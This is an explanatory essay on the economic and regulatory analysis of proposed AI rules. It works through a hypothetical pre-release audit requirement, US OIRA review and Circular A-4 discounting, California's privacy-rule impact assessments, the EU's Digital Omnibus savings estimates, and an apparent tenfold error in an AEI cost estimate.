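# Economic and regulatory analysis for AI policy research

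## What an economist asks about a proposed AI rule

Economic analysis of regulation is the study of what people spend to obey a rule, what harm the rule prevents, how it changes their behavior, and who ends up better or worse off. Governments have long applied it to rules on air pollution, medicines and car safety, but artificial intelligence is a newer subject. Many of the AI rules now under discussion would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The case for these rules usually starts from a danger, for example that a model might help someone build a weapon. An economist who accepts the danger still asks what failure the rule corrects, what baseline to compare it with, what it would cost, and how people would respond.

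### The audit example

Suppose the United States required an outside audit before the release of any model trained with more than a set number of computing operations, called a training-compute threshold. Eight developers have models that large, and each spends $25 million a year on the audits, for a direct cost of $200 million a year. Each year's new models add $60 billion a year in consumer surplus (roughly, what the models are worth to users beyond what they pay), and the audit delays those models by one month.

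The rule and all of these numbers are invented, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. This set-up, called the audit example from here on, doesn't include a figure for the harm that the audits prevent. That figure is the hardest to find, and whether the rule is worth having depends on it.

### The failure that a rule corrects

A buyer and a seller who agree to a deal usually both gain from it, so economists want a reason before supporting a rule that interferes. The most common reason is an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI. The developer earns a fee and the user gets the pictures, while the victim, who had no part in the deal, suffers the psychological and social harm. A developer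 that never pays for that harm has too little reason to spend money preventing it. The incentive is even weaker when the harm is spread across many people, slow to appear or hard to trace to one company.

Safety research has a different problem, which is that it is easy to copy. A developer that looks for a new way to control its models pays up front for every attempt, including those that fail. If one succeeds, rivals can often use the idea for much less. The developer keeps only part of the value it created, so it tends to spend less on such work than the work is worth to everyone. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this very probably leaves exploratory safety research undersupplied, more so than small refinements of existing techniques. Reputation creates a similar problem. A disaster at one AI company would frighten customers away from all of them,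 so each can rely on the others' caution and skimp on its own.

How good is the evidence? Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey shows what experts want, but it doesn't measure the gap between the research's return to a company and its return to society. Trout also recommends mandatory insurance while working for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund Trout's research.

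*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes the argument more formally, by modeling a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates further down the chain. The companies that build the products generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits, because each is trying to win customers from the others. This result comes from a mathematical model without data from real companies, but it is a reason not to treat "the AI industry" as a single actor that neglects safety at every level.

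Trout reaches a similar view by comparing kinds of accident. Chatbots sometimes make up facts, which puts off customers, especially in fields such as finance where mistakes are expensive. A company that fixes the problem will sell more, so companies don't need to be ordered to work on it. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and extra testing can lose them if a less cautious rival releases first. The shortfall in safety work is therefore likely to be worst for rare, very large harms and for harms to outsiders.

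Even if all of this is right, the audit in the example may not be a good rule. An audit before release does not stop rivals from copying safety research, and the usual remedy for that market failure is a public research grant. The audit might also look for the wrong things. If the auditors spent their month checking for made-up facts, the $200 million would mostly pay for work that companies already do to compete. If they checked whether a model gives dangerous help to a would-be poisoner, they would at least be examining a harm that the market leaves out, though they might be bad at finding it. Even a rule that fixes a real market failure can cost more than the failure did.

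### Compared with what

Analysts measure every effect of a proposed rule against a baseline, which a primer from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, describes as what happens to the problem if the government does nothing new. The baseline differs from current conditions because developers' practices would keep changing without a new law. Several leading developers have already adopted common safety measures voluntarily, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which adds that evidence on how well these measures work over the long term is limited.

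The choice of baseline can greatly change a rule's estimated costs and benefits. The $200 million in the audit example rests on the assumption that none of the eight developers would buy such an audit unless the law required it. If six of them would have bought one anyway, the rule would add only $50 million a year in cost, and its benefit would be only the harm prevented at the other two. Advocates of a rule can overlook the smaller benefit, and opponents the smaller cost.

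A serious accident would also change the baseline. Trout describes how, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, American nuclear operators saw that one careless operator could ruin the rest and set up their own body to inspect and grade plants. It had some success, backed by a federal regulator that could still take away a license. An analyst who assumes that AI companies would do nothing after a comparable accident will overstate what a rule achieves. But this kind of self-regulation would come only after the accident, so an analyst who relies on it has to justify the wait.

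### What the rule costs

The $200 million is a compliance cost, which is what a regulated company spends on staff time, equipment and outside services to obey a rule. Companies can document this figure most easily, and it is the small one in the audit example.

The large cost is an opportunity cost, the value of the best thing given up. Users wait a month for new models worth $60 billion a year to them, so the delay costs them $5 billion, 25 times what the developers spend on audits. A delay can also have option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Since the $5 billion is calculated directly from an invented input, it is fair to ask whether $60 billion is realistic.

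Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. Company accounts don't show this surplus, especially when most users pay nothing. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by asking about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under that curve gives an average value of $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this comes to $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, so sales figures leave out most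 of the value users get from them.

These are answers to a hypothetical question, and they vary widely around the average. Half of users would have given up their month for about $11, while 12% turned down even $500. The true average may be higher, because the researchers counted no value above $500. The estimate also leaves out companies' profits and any harm or benefit to outsiders.

For the audit example, the total matters less than its growth, because a delay to new models leaves the old ones in place. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the same measure, puts the surplus at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. That $67 billion rise is close to the invented $60 billion, but part of it came from first-time AI users, some of whom would have started without any new model. Nguyen's method of splitting the growth, applied to the published averages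 and user numbers, attributes about $31 billion of the $56 billion rise up to March 2026 to higher valuations per user, about $20 billion to new users, and the rest to the two combined. Valuations per user fell slightly after March. So $60 billion is the right order of magnitude for American consumers, but probably too high for the contribution of new models alone.

Some payments under a rule are transfers, such as taxes and fines, which move money from one party to another without using up resources and so are not a cost to society. If a developer skipped its audit and paid a $10 million fine, the Treasury would gain what the developer lost. An auditor's fee is a cost to society because it pays for skilled hours that the auditor could have spent on something else. Analysts leave transfers out of the total but report them separately, since they still matter to the people who pay. Ordinary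 cost-benefit analysis is therefore poorly suited to rules whose main purpose is to move money. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the White House should exempt these rules from its requirement for such analysis because it gives little useful guidance. A tax on AI developers would raise the same difficulty.

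Costs and benefits also arrive in different years. To compare them, analysts convert each stream into a present value: a stream of future costs or benefits expressed as one sum today, using a discount rate. The discount rate is the percentage by which a dollar loses value for each year that one has to wait for it. The White House office that reviews federal rules, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), happens to use the audit example's own figure in an illustration. In OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a rule that costs $200 million a year forever has a present value of $2.9 billion at a 7% rate. For a cost that never ends, the sum is just the yearly amount divided by the rate:

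$200 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $2.9 billion

At 3% the same costs come to $6.7 billion, and at 2% to $10 billion. Circular A-4, the federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, currently calls for both 3% and 7%. President Trump revoked a 2023 version that favored lower rates and restored the 2003 version, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that follows US environmental data. The choice of rate matters most when the benefits are far in the future. Preventing $1 billion of damage thirty years from now is worth about $550 million today at 2% and about $130 million at 7%. Assuming that an AI rule will last forever is also bold. If the audit example lasted five years, its direct cost at 7% would be about $820 million.

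### What people do in response

So far we have assumed that the eight developers pay and otherwise carry on as before, but real companies rarely do. The developers might raise prices, train models just under the threshold, release abroad first, or combine improvements into fewer, larger launches.

The effect of a price rise on what people buy depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another, usually price, changes by one percent. If a chatbot's price rises by 1% and its subscriptions fall by 2%, the elasticity is −2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a hint that the elasticity is large in magnitude for any single chatbot. People who used several AI tools did not value them detectably more than people who used one, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If the tools are such close substitutes, a developer that raised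 its price alone would lose many customers. When the same cost applies to all eight developers at once, customers have fewer alternatives, so the developers can sustain a price rise more easily.

The incidence of a cost is who finally bears it, regardless of who the law says must pay. Each developer in the audit example pays $25 million. It may recover some of that from subscribers by raising prices, which economists call pass-through, and shareholders may bear some through lower returns. Free users have no price to raise, but they could face tighter limits on use.

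### The fields that study these questions

Industrial organization is the study of how companies compete, including how many a market can support, what they charge and what they invest in. Tsoy's model belongs to this field. In the audit example, an industrial organization economist would ask whether a cost of $25 million a year is trivial for the largest developer but serious for the eighth largest.

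Trade economics studies why goods, services and investment cross borders, and what happens when governments tax or block them. In AI policy it covers tariffs and export controls on chips, and what happens when one country requires an audit and its neighbor does not.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money so that options can be compared. It counts lives saved using the value of a statistical life, a money value for small reductions in the risk of death. The method mainly tests efficiency, meaning whether total gains exceed total losses, regardless of who gains or loses. In *Advice on Guidance*, a review of a draft of Circular A-4, Blomquist recommends separate estimates of the net benefits to particular groups as an important complement. Those estimates also need credible baselines and must allow for how people and markets react.

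A regulatory impact assessment is a government's written estimate of what a proposed rule would cost and achieve, compared with alternatives. Americans usually call it a regulatory impact analysis. The Mercatus Center lists the main elements as a statement of why the rule is needed, a look at other approaches, a cost-benefit analysis and, in some cases, a cost-effectiveness analysis. A cost-effectiveness analysis compares the costs of different ways to reach the same goal.

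The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced a typical regulatory impact analysis in October 2026, for a proposal to change emission standards for oil and gas wells. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) starts from a baseline, puts compliance costs into a model of supply and demand, and calculates the change in economic surplus from 2027 to 2050. The estimated gain in surplus comes with an increase in emissions. EPA's analysts could use air-quality modeling to estimate how those emissions affect ozone and, in turn, people's health. For the audit example, they would need a comparable way to estimate how many accidents an audit prevents.

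## How governments assess a rule, and which AI rules escape assessment

EPA wrote its analysis of the oil and gas proposal because presidents of both parties have required one for major federal rules since 1981. The current order, Executive Order 12866 of 1993, applies to federal agencies. Much of American AI policy so far has come from Congress, state legislatures and companies that make voluntary promises, none of which the order covers.

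### From a problem to a published rule

If Congress gave a federal agency the power to require the audits in the audit example, the agency would have to follow the steps in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, which Clark (2025) wrote as acting head of OIRA.

The agency must first state the problem it wants to solve. It usually starts with an externality or another market failure, but it must not assume that the failure exists or that one rule would correct it. It should also estimate the failure's size. If the agency can't find a market failure but its calculations still show a large net benefit, Clark suggests checking for a missing cost or an implausible assumption.

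Next, the agency considers its options, including doing nothing new. In the audit example, it might consider a higher training-compute threshold that covers only three developers, or an audit in the month after release instead of the month before. The later audit would avoid most of the $5 billion a year that users lose by waiting, but it would find some dangers only after the public had the model. The agency would then have to decide whether finding those dangers a month earlier is worth about $5 billion a year.

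The agency then estimates the costs and benefits of each option against the baseline, year by year, and summarizes them at discount rates of 3% and 7%. Clark calls opportunity cost the comprehensive principle for counting costs, so the agency should count the delay to developers even though it involves no direct payment. The agency describes in words any cost or benefit it can't put a dollar value on. Unless the law requires something else, it should choose the option with the largest net benefits.

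The agency also has to test its assumptions. When a rule's effects exceed $1 billion, Circular A-4 requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The audit example costs $5.2 billion a year, so the agency would need a probability distribution for the value of new models and another for the accidents that audits prevent. Surveys can help with the first, but there is very little data for the second.

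OIRA reviews the draft if the rule is "significant", which includes any rule likely to have an effect of $100 million or more a year and any rule that raises novel legal or policy issues. A rule requiring AI audits would probably meet both criteria. OIRA passes the draft to other departments and White House offices, generally for up to 90 days, and can return it with a public letter if the analysis is poor. The reviewers are outside the agency but work for the same president. They also check whether the rule fits the president's priorities, so a rule that the president dislikes can fail review even if its analysis is careful.

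After the review, the agency publishes its proposal and takes public comments. Developers can correct the agency's figures on audit costs, and safety researchers can correct its account of what audits find. The agency then revises the rule, sends the final version to OIRA for another review, and publishes it.

Anyone the rule harms can then go to court, where judges may ask whether the law allows the rule and whether the agency reasoned properly. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency that used an old consumer protection law to require AI audits would have to persuade judges that Congress had given it that power.

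Judges strike down decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that an agency must give a reason for each choice in its analysis. The standard is forgiving. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a data-collection rule from the commodities regulator, even though the regulator had not estimated how much the rule would help by preventing financial crises. That precedent would help an agency defend a rule meant to prevent rare AI disasters, which would also lack an estimate of that benefit. The end of Chevron deference is therefore probably a bigger danger to an AI rule than weak quantitative analysis.

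### What changed in 2025

In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, issued a version of Circular A-4 that set a default discount rate of 2% and let agencies give extra weight to gains for poorer people. President Trump revoked that version through Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which ordered a return to the 2003 version. The 2003 version still applies in late 2026.

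The two versions also differ on whose gains and losses count. The 2003 text focuses on people in the United States. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared it with a draft of its replacement and found that the draft allowed more consideration of effects abroad, including those on foreigners living there. This difference could be large for AI, because a misused model could do much of its harm in other countries, and users there also lose when a release is late.

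Executive Order 14192 also set up the ten-for-one rule, which requires an agency issuing one new regulation to name at least ten to repeal. For fiscal year 2025, the order required agencies to keep the total cost of their new rules, net of repeals, well below zero. For later years, OMB gives each agency a cost allowance. To issue the audit rule, an agency with no spare allowance would have to cut $200 million a year in other regulatory costs, or $5.2 billion if OMB also counted the delay.

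The allowance ignores benefits. A $200 million rule that prevents $2 billion of harm uses as much of it as a $200 million rule that prevents none. Cost-benefit analysis is meant to distinguish between them, so the allowance works against the method that the same administration tells its agencies to use. The order exempts rules on national security and foreign affairs, and OMB can exempt others, so the allowance might not apply to an AI rule aimed at weapons.

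Executive Order 14215 brought the independent agencies under OIRA review from April 2025. These include the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, any of which might write rules that affect AI companies. Many independent agencies had published only qualitative analyses or none. Clark's guidance also extends review to guidance documents, so an agency can't avoid OIRA by presenting its AI policy as advice rather than a rule.

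### Could cost-benefit analysis stop an AI rule?

A 2024 study written for readers in the effective altruism movement asked whether these requirements could stop a federal rule on frontier AI. The researcher initially suspected that the official method might exaggerate the cost of slowing AI down, but later doubted this suspicion. The study draws on legal and economic literature and conversations with three lawyers, one of whom had advised OIRA. Most of its judgments rest on the views of two to four people, and the researcher called their own understanding "rickety".

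The study concluded that cost-benefit analysis was unlikely to stop such a rule. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA review, and some of those come back in a revised form. Of the rules that opponents challenge in court, about 30% fail. If both rates applied to a frontier AI rule, its chance of surviving both steps would be about two in three:

0.94 × 0.70 ≈ 0.66

Even that overstates the risk that the analysis poses to a rule, because the two rates include failures that the analysis didn't cause. Agencies withdraw rules for political reasons, and most lawsuits are decided on procedure or legal authority. But the rates leave out any rule that an agency dropped before it reached OIRA, and neither rate comes from frontier AI.

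The study's other reason is that the analysis often has little influence. Agencies frequently write it after they have settled on the rule. In a sample of 167 large rules from 2015 to 2018, agencies put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits in only 37. OIRA, with roughly 50 staff, tends to give way when the president wants a rule. If this is right, the analysis would also do little to improve an AI rule, even if, for instance, it showed the agency that a later audit costs far less.

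Parts of the study are out of date. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference just before the study was published, which the researcher noted at the top. The study counted a rule as large if its yearly effect was above $200 million. That threshold came from an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. OIRA's May list of pending rules, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), uses $100 million.

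The study also warned that a second Trump administration might bring back cost caps, and that these could be a strong constraint. They seem to have been a weaker one in Trump's first term, when officials at three of five agencies told Congress's auditors that they had not had to postpone any planned rule, but the cap then was two-for-one. The finding that cost-benefit analysis alone would rarely stop an AI rule still looks right. The cap, the president's priorities and the question of legal authority are now much more serious obstacles.

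### California and the advantage of a statute

California requires a standardized regulatory impact assessment for any "major regulation", meaning an agency rule with an expected economic impact above $50 million in a twelve-month period. The agency estimates the rule's benefits and its effects on jobs, investment, innovation and the state's businesses, and compares alternatives. The state's Department of Finance comments on the assessment but can't veto the rule. The public then has at least 45 days to respond, and the Office of Administrative Law checks that the agency has followed the law.

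Courts can enforce the requirement to assess economic effects. In 2013 the California Supreme Court held a property tax rule for oil refineries invalid because the tax board had not adequately assessed its economic impact. So when the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on automated decision-making, it had to publish an assessment, and businesses disputed its figures.

The California legislature does not have to compare a bill's costs with its benefits. SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, is a statute, so no agency had to make that comparison either. Legislative staff do analyze bills, but their cost estimates mainly cover the state's own budget. Similarly, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what a federal bill would cost the government and, for large mandates, what it would cost companies, but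 does not compare those costs with the harm the bill would prevent.

If a California agency required the audit in the example, the $200 million cost would be far above the threshold for a full assessment. The same audit might get no assessment if the legislature wrote it into law, even though developers would pay the same amount and their users would wait just as long.

### How the European Union does it

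With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose European laws, so its impact assessment covers the law itself, before the European Parliament and the Council of member governments vote on it. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, that the Commission's rules call for an assessment when a proposal would have major effects or when the Commission has a choice between policy options.

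European Commission staff define the problem, compare options, estimate their economic, social and environmental effects, and consult the people affected. The draft assessment then goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes as independent quality control. The board's verdicts are public. For example, it gave a positive overall opinion on a plan for EU-wide company law in *Impact assessment / 28th regime* (2026). The Parliament and the Council can also examine the assessment.

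Courts enforce these steps weakly. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Czech challenge to a firearms law that had no impact assessment, finding that lawmakers had enough other information.

The Commission assessed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, but the Parliament and the Council then added duties that the assessment had not covered. One requires companies to make sure their staff understand AI. Others apply to general-purpose models, and these rules include a training-compute threshold. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, therefore got much less economic analysis than the rules on, say, AI in hiring.

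### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls medical equipment. Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into products, but the technical standards for complying with them weren't ready.

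The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because, Niestadt reports, it considered the amendments "technical in nature", which some stakeholders disputed. Instead, it published estimated savings of between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

| Change to the AI Act | How the Commission calculated the saving | Saving per year |
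|---|---|---|
| Training staff in AI no longer compulsory | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties postponed | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration for exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
| Some supervision moved to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

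The largest saving depends on the weakest estimate, the Commission's guess that the legal duty adds €1,000 per company to the cost of training that companies would provide anyway. The survey evidence for this figure is thin. About 36% of the companies that answered put their extra yearly cost between zero and €10,000. If the true average were €300, the saving would fall to about €67 million.

The 34% in the second row comes from the same survey, of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. It asked how much more compliance would cost without the standards. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, about 27% expected 20–50%, and the remaining 40% gave no figure. Using 80% for the top group and midpoints for the other two gives exactly 34%, but only if everyone who gave no figure counts as expecting no increase at all:

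0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 ≈ 34

Without those companies, the average is about 57% and the saving rises to between €113 million and €340 million, so the estimate that includes them may well be too low. The saving is also temporary because the extra cost disappears once the standards exist, but the Commission lists it as recurring.

The bigger problem is that Commission staff put no price on the benefits that postponement could delay. They accepted that the AI Act's benefits for society and for fundamental rights might come later, but judged the delay proportionate. They expected no change in safety because the requirements would stay the same, but a safety requirement cannot prevent harm until it applies. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the savings estimates for the Commission's digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided". The charge of one-sidedness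 is hard to dispute, because the table has no column for harm.

Postponement may still have been the right choice, because making companies comply without standards could have wasted a lot of money for little extra safety. A full assessment would have compared the delay with other options, such as postponing only the duties that depended on the missing standards.

The law passed within eight months. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its text on June 16, and the final version took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). High-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's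 savings estimates cover only the proposal, so they don't include the effects of that ban.

The Commission has skipped assessments elsewhere too. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) concerned three sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming, which the Commission had treated as urgent. In one case Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on a draft. The Ombudsman found that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. The finding doesn't cover the AI law, for which the Commission gave a different reason for skipping an assessment.

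In April 2026, the European Commission promised in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) that more proposals would get an impact assessment and that each assessment would concentrate on the most important effects. But its listed grounds for urgency include a "political context" that calls for quick action, a description that could fit almost any proposal. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objected that the reform contained no objective legal test for urgency and no special procedure for omnibus laws.

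### Promises and export controls

A government can also get companies to act without making a rule. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. No agency had issued a regulation, so nobody had to estimate what the testing would cost or what harm it would prevent. If the eight developers in the audit example made the same promise, the effect on them and their users could be much the same as under a rule, at least while they kept their word. The promise would also become part of the baseline for any later rule.

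OIRA can review export controls on most AI chips because those chips are commercial products. Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions from review, but, as Clark's guidance makes clear, the exemption does not cover exports of non-defense goods.

Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can issue export controls without first asking for public comment, and companies can't challenge them on the usual ground that they are "arbitrary or capricious". The ten-for-one order exempts national security and foreign affairs rules, and this exemption doesn't exclude rules on commercial exports, so the order probably doesn't restrain chip controls either. The department can also impose a license requirement by writing to a single chipmaker. Such a letter isn't a general rule, so it may never go to OIRA, even if it costs the company billions of dollars in sales.

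## Counting what it costs companies to comply

Governments that estimate the cost of a rule mostly start from one formula:

cost = companies covered × hours per company × hourly wage + outside services

Analysts estimate compliance costs separately for the first year, when companies have to set up new procedures, and for later years, when they only have to maintain them. Analysts should count only the hours of work that companies would not have done without the regulation.

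In the audit example, suppose each developer's $25 million is made up of 50,000 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, plus $15 million in fees to outside auditors:

8 × (50,000 × $200 + $15 million) = $200 million

Errors in a compliance cost estimate multiply. If the true hours and wage are 50% and 30% higher than estimated, the true staff cost is nearly double the estimate. The number of companies matters even more. A training-compute threshold might apply to eight companies, while a rule on how businesses use AI can apply to tens of thousands.

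### California's estimate

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making are of the second kind. They came in a package that also covers yearly cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and updates to older privacy rules. A business must write a risk assessment before it handles personal information in ways that could seriously threaten people's privacy. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the costs on the agency's behalf in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

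For the risk assessments, people in the industry helped them arrive at 120 hours of extra work per business. For the wage, they averaged the hourly pay of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which comes to about $56.40:

120 × $56.40 = $6,768 per business

A plain average assumes that the three groups share the work equally, but Behnke and colleagues had no data on the real split. If lawyers did half of the work and the other two groups did a quarter each, the cost would be about $8,100.

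They also didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to write a risk assessment. They estimated a first-year cost of $89 million if 25% had to (13,082 businesses), $177 million if 50% had to (26,163), and $354 million if all of them had to. The average of the three, $207 million, became the official figure. They assumed later years would cost 15–30% of that, or $31–62 million a year.

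The estimate for automated decisions is based on weaker evidence. Businesses would have to tell people when software makes important decisions about them, explain how it works, and in many cases let them opt out. Behnke and colleagues assumed that this would take a software developer four to six hours a day for 60 working days, based on their own understanding of the rule and the hours experts had estimated for the other parts. At $91.14 an hour, that is $21,874 to $32,810 per business. The same three scenarios gave an average of $835 million in the first year, and $125–250 million a year after that. The whole package would cost $3.5 billion in the first year, mostly for cybersecurity audits.

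The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, hired two consultants to check these numbers. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) point out that the wage figures leave out health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which add at least 30%. That correction is hard to dispute and would raise the $207 million to about $269 million. They also object that the count excludes companies that sell to Californians but have no employees in the state.

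Their best point is that when people opt out, someone has to make decisions about them without the software, perhaps for years. The estimate includes developers' time to build the opt-out and a smaller allowance for later years, but it has no separate line for the staff who would do this work by hand.

Behnke and colleagues' 120 hours cover only the time to organize information that, in their view, existing law already required businesses to collect. They say a complete risk assessment usually takes several employees months. If many businesses were ignoring the existing law, the new rule would cost them far more than $6,768.

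### What the rule was supposed to save

Behnke and colleagues could put a price on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime. They took the losses that Californians had reported to the FBI for seven kinds of cybercrime and projected them to 2036. They multiplied the result by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware gang's victims reported the crime. Finally, they assumed that the rule would prevent 12.6% of the losses. For 2036 this gives:

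$105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 ≈ $66.3 billion

The same calculation gives only $1.5 billion for 2027. Almost all the benefit therefore depends on how fast cybercrime grows, and Genest and Williams found a mistake in the growth rates.

Reported losses from corporate data breaches rose 529% between 2016 and 2023, to about 6.3 times their original level. Behnke and colleagues divided 529% by eight years to get 66% a year, then compounded that rate to project future losses. But compounding 66% a year over the seven years from 2016 to 2023 would have produced a 35-fold rise. The correct annual rate is 30%. Correcting the rates for all seven crimes reduces projected losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

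The California Department of Finance (2024) had reviewed the assessment before this and generally agreed with its method. The department did not mention the growth rates in its letter, but it did catch a different error. The assessment described a $6 billion gain in state revenue as 0.3%, which would mean California collects about $2 trillion a year.

With the growth rates corrected, the benefit in 2036 would fall to about $5.8 billion, still far above that year's compliance cost of roughly $500 million. The assumption that the rule would prevent 12.6% of losses is a bigger worry. It comes from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost more at companies that were badly out of compliance with existing rules than at the average company. Those companies probably differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much a new audit would prevent. If the rule prevented only 1% of losses, the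 benefit in 2036 would be about $460 million, and the rule would roughly break even that year.

Genest and Williams also noticed that the assessment uses different baselines for costs and benefits. Its cost estimate assumes that businesses already do most of what the rule requires, while its benefit estimate assumes that the rule will change their behavior enough to prevent billions of dollars in crime. The difference may be partly defensible, since an audit can reveal that a company isn't doing what it thought it was. But fixing the problems an audit finds also costs money, and the cost estimate covers mainly the paperwork.

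According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), a stricter version of the agency's proposed regulations would have raised the first-year cost from $3.5 billion to $6.4 billion. The agency rejected that version without weighing the extra cost against the extra benefits, which it lacked the information to estimate.

### How the cost fell by half

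The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the package in May 2025 and adopted the final version in July. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* puts the cost over ten years at $4.8 billion, down from $9.7 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for $3.4 billion of the new total, risk assessments for $621 million and automated decisions for $448 million.

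Much of the saving came from covering fewer businesses. The rules on automated decisions now apply only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in an important decision. The agency estimates that they now cover 5,233 businesses, or 10% of the total, compared with 25% in the lowest of the three original scenarios.

Part of the saving came from a change in how the agency estimated costs, which didn't reduce the work companies had to do. The agency decided that all businesses should already be following a recognized cybersecurity framework, because existing law requires reasonable security. It therefore cut its estimate of audit hours by 30% for businesses that had not previously received that reduction.

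The National Law Review (2025) reported the agency's projection that businesses would save about $2.25 billion, or 64%, in the first year. But the new version phases in the audits over three years, so businesses are only postponing some of that spending. The 50% fall over ten years is a better measure of the change.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates the narrower rule's benefits at $282 billion over ten years, $96 billion more than the $186 billion estimated for the broader rule. The estimate rose because the new version starts a year later, which adds a year of growth at the mistaken rate for data breaches, which was far too high. The ten-year window now ends in 2037, when the projected benefit is $111 billion. That is 67% more than the old figure for 2036, about the increase that one more year at that rate would produce.

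### A tenfold slip

Analysts may be tempted to estimate the total cost of a rule that applies widely. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, did so before the agency narrowed the package. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) puts the ten-year present value of the costs at $4–7 billion for the risk assessments and $18–28 billion for the rules on automated decisions, using a 2% discount rate.

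Anyone can repeat the calculation. The first-year cost counts once, and the later cost counts nine times, with each year discounted a little more than the last. At 2%, those nine years together are worth 8.0 times the yearly amount. For risk assessments, the low and high estimates are:

$207 million ÷ 1.02 + 8.0 × $31 million ≈ $0.45 billion

$207 million ÷ 1.02 + 8.0 × $62 million ≈ $0.70 billion

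The article's figures are about ten times too high, and the same is true in its other scenarios.

| Ten-year cost at 2% | AEI's article | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, average of the three scenarios | $4–7 billion | $0.45–0.7 billion |
| Automated decisions, average of the three scenarios | $18–28 billion | $1.8–2.8 billion |
| Risk assessments, all 52,326 businesses | $8–12 billion | $0.8–1.2 billion |
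| Automated decisions, all 52,326 businesses | $31–49 billion | $3.1–4.8 billion |

An error this regular probably comes from a single spreadsheet mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. The article still had no correction in October 2025.

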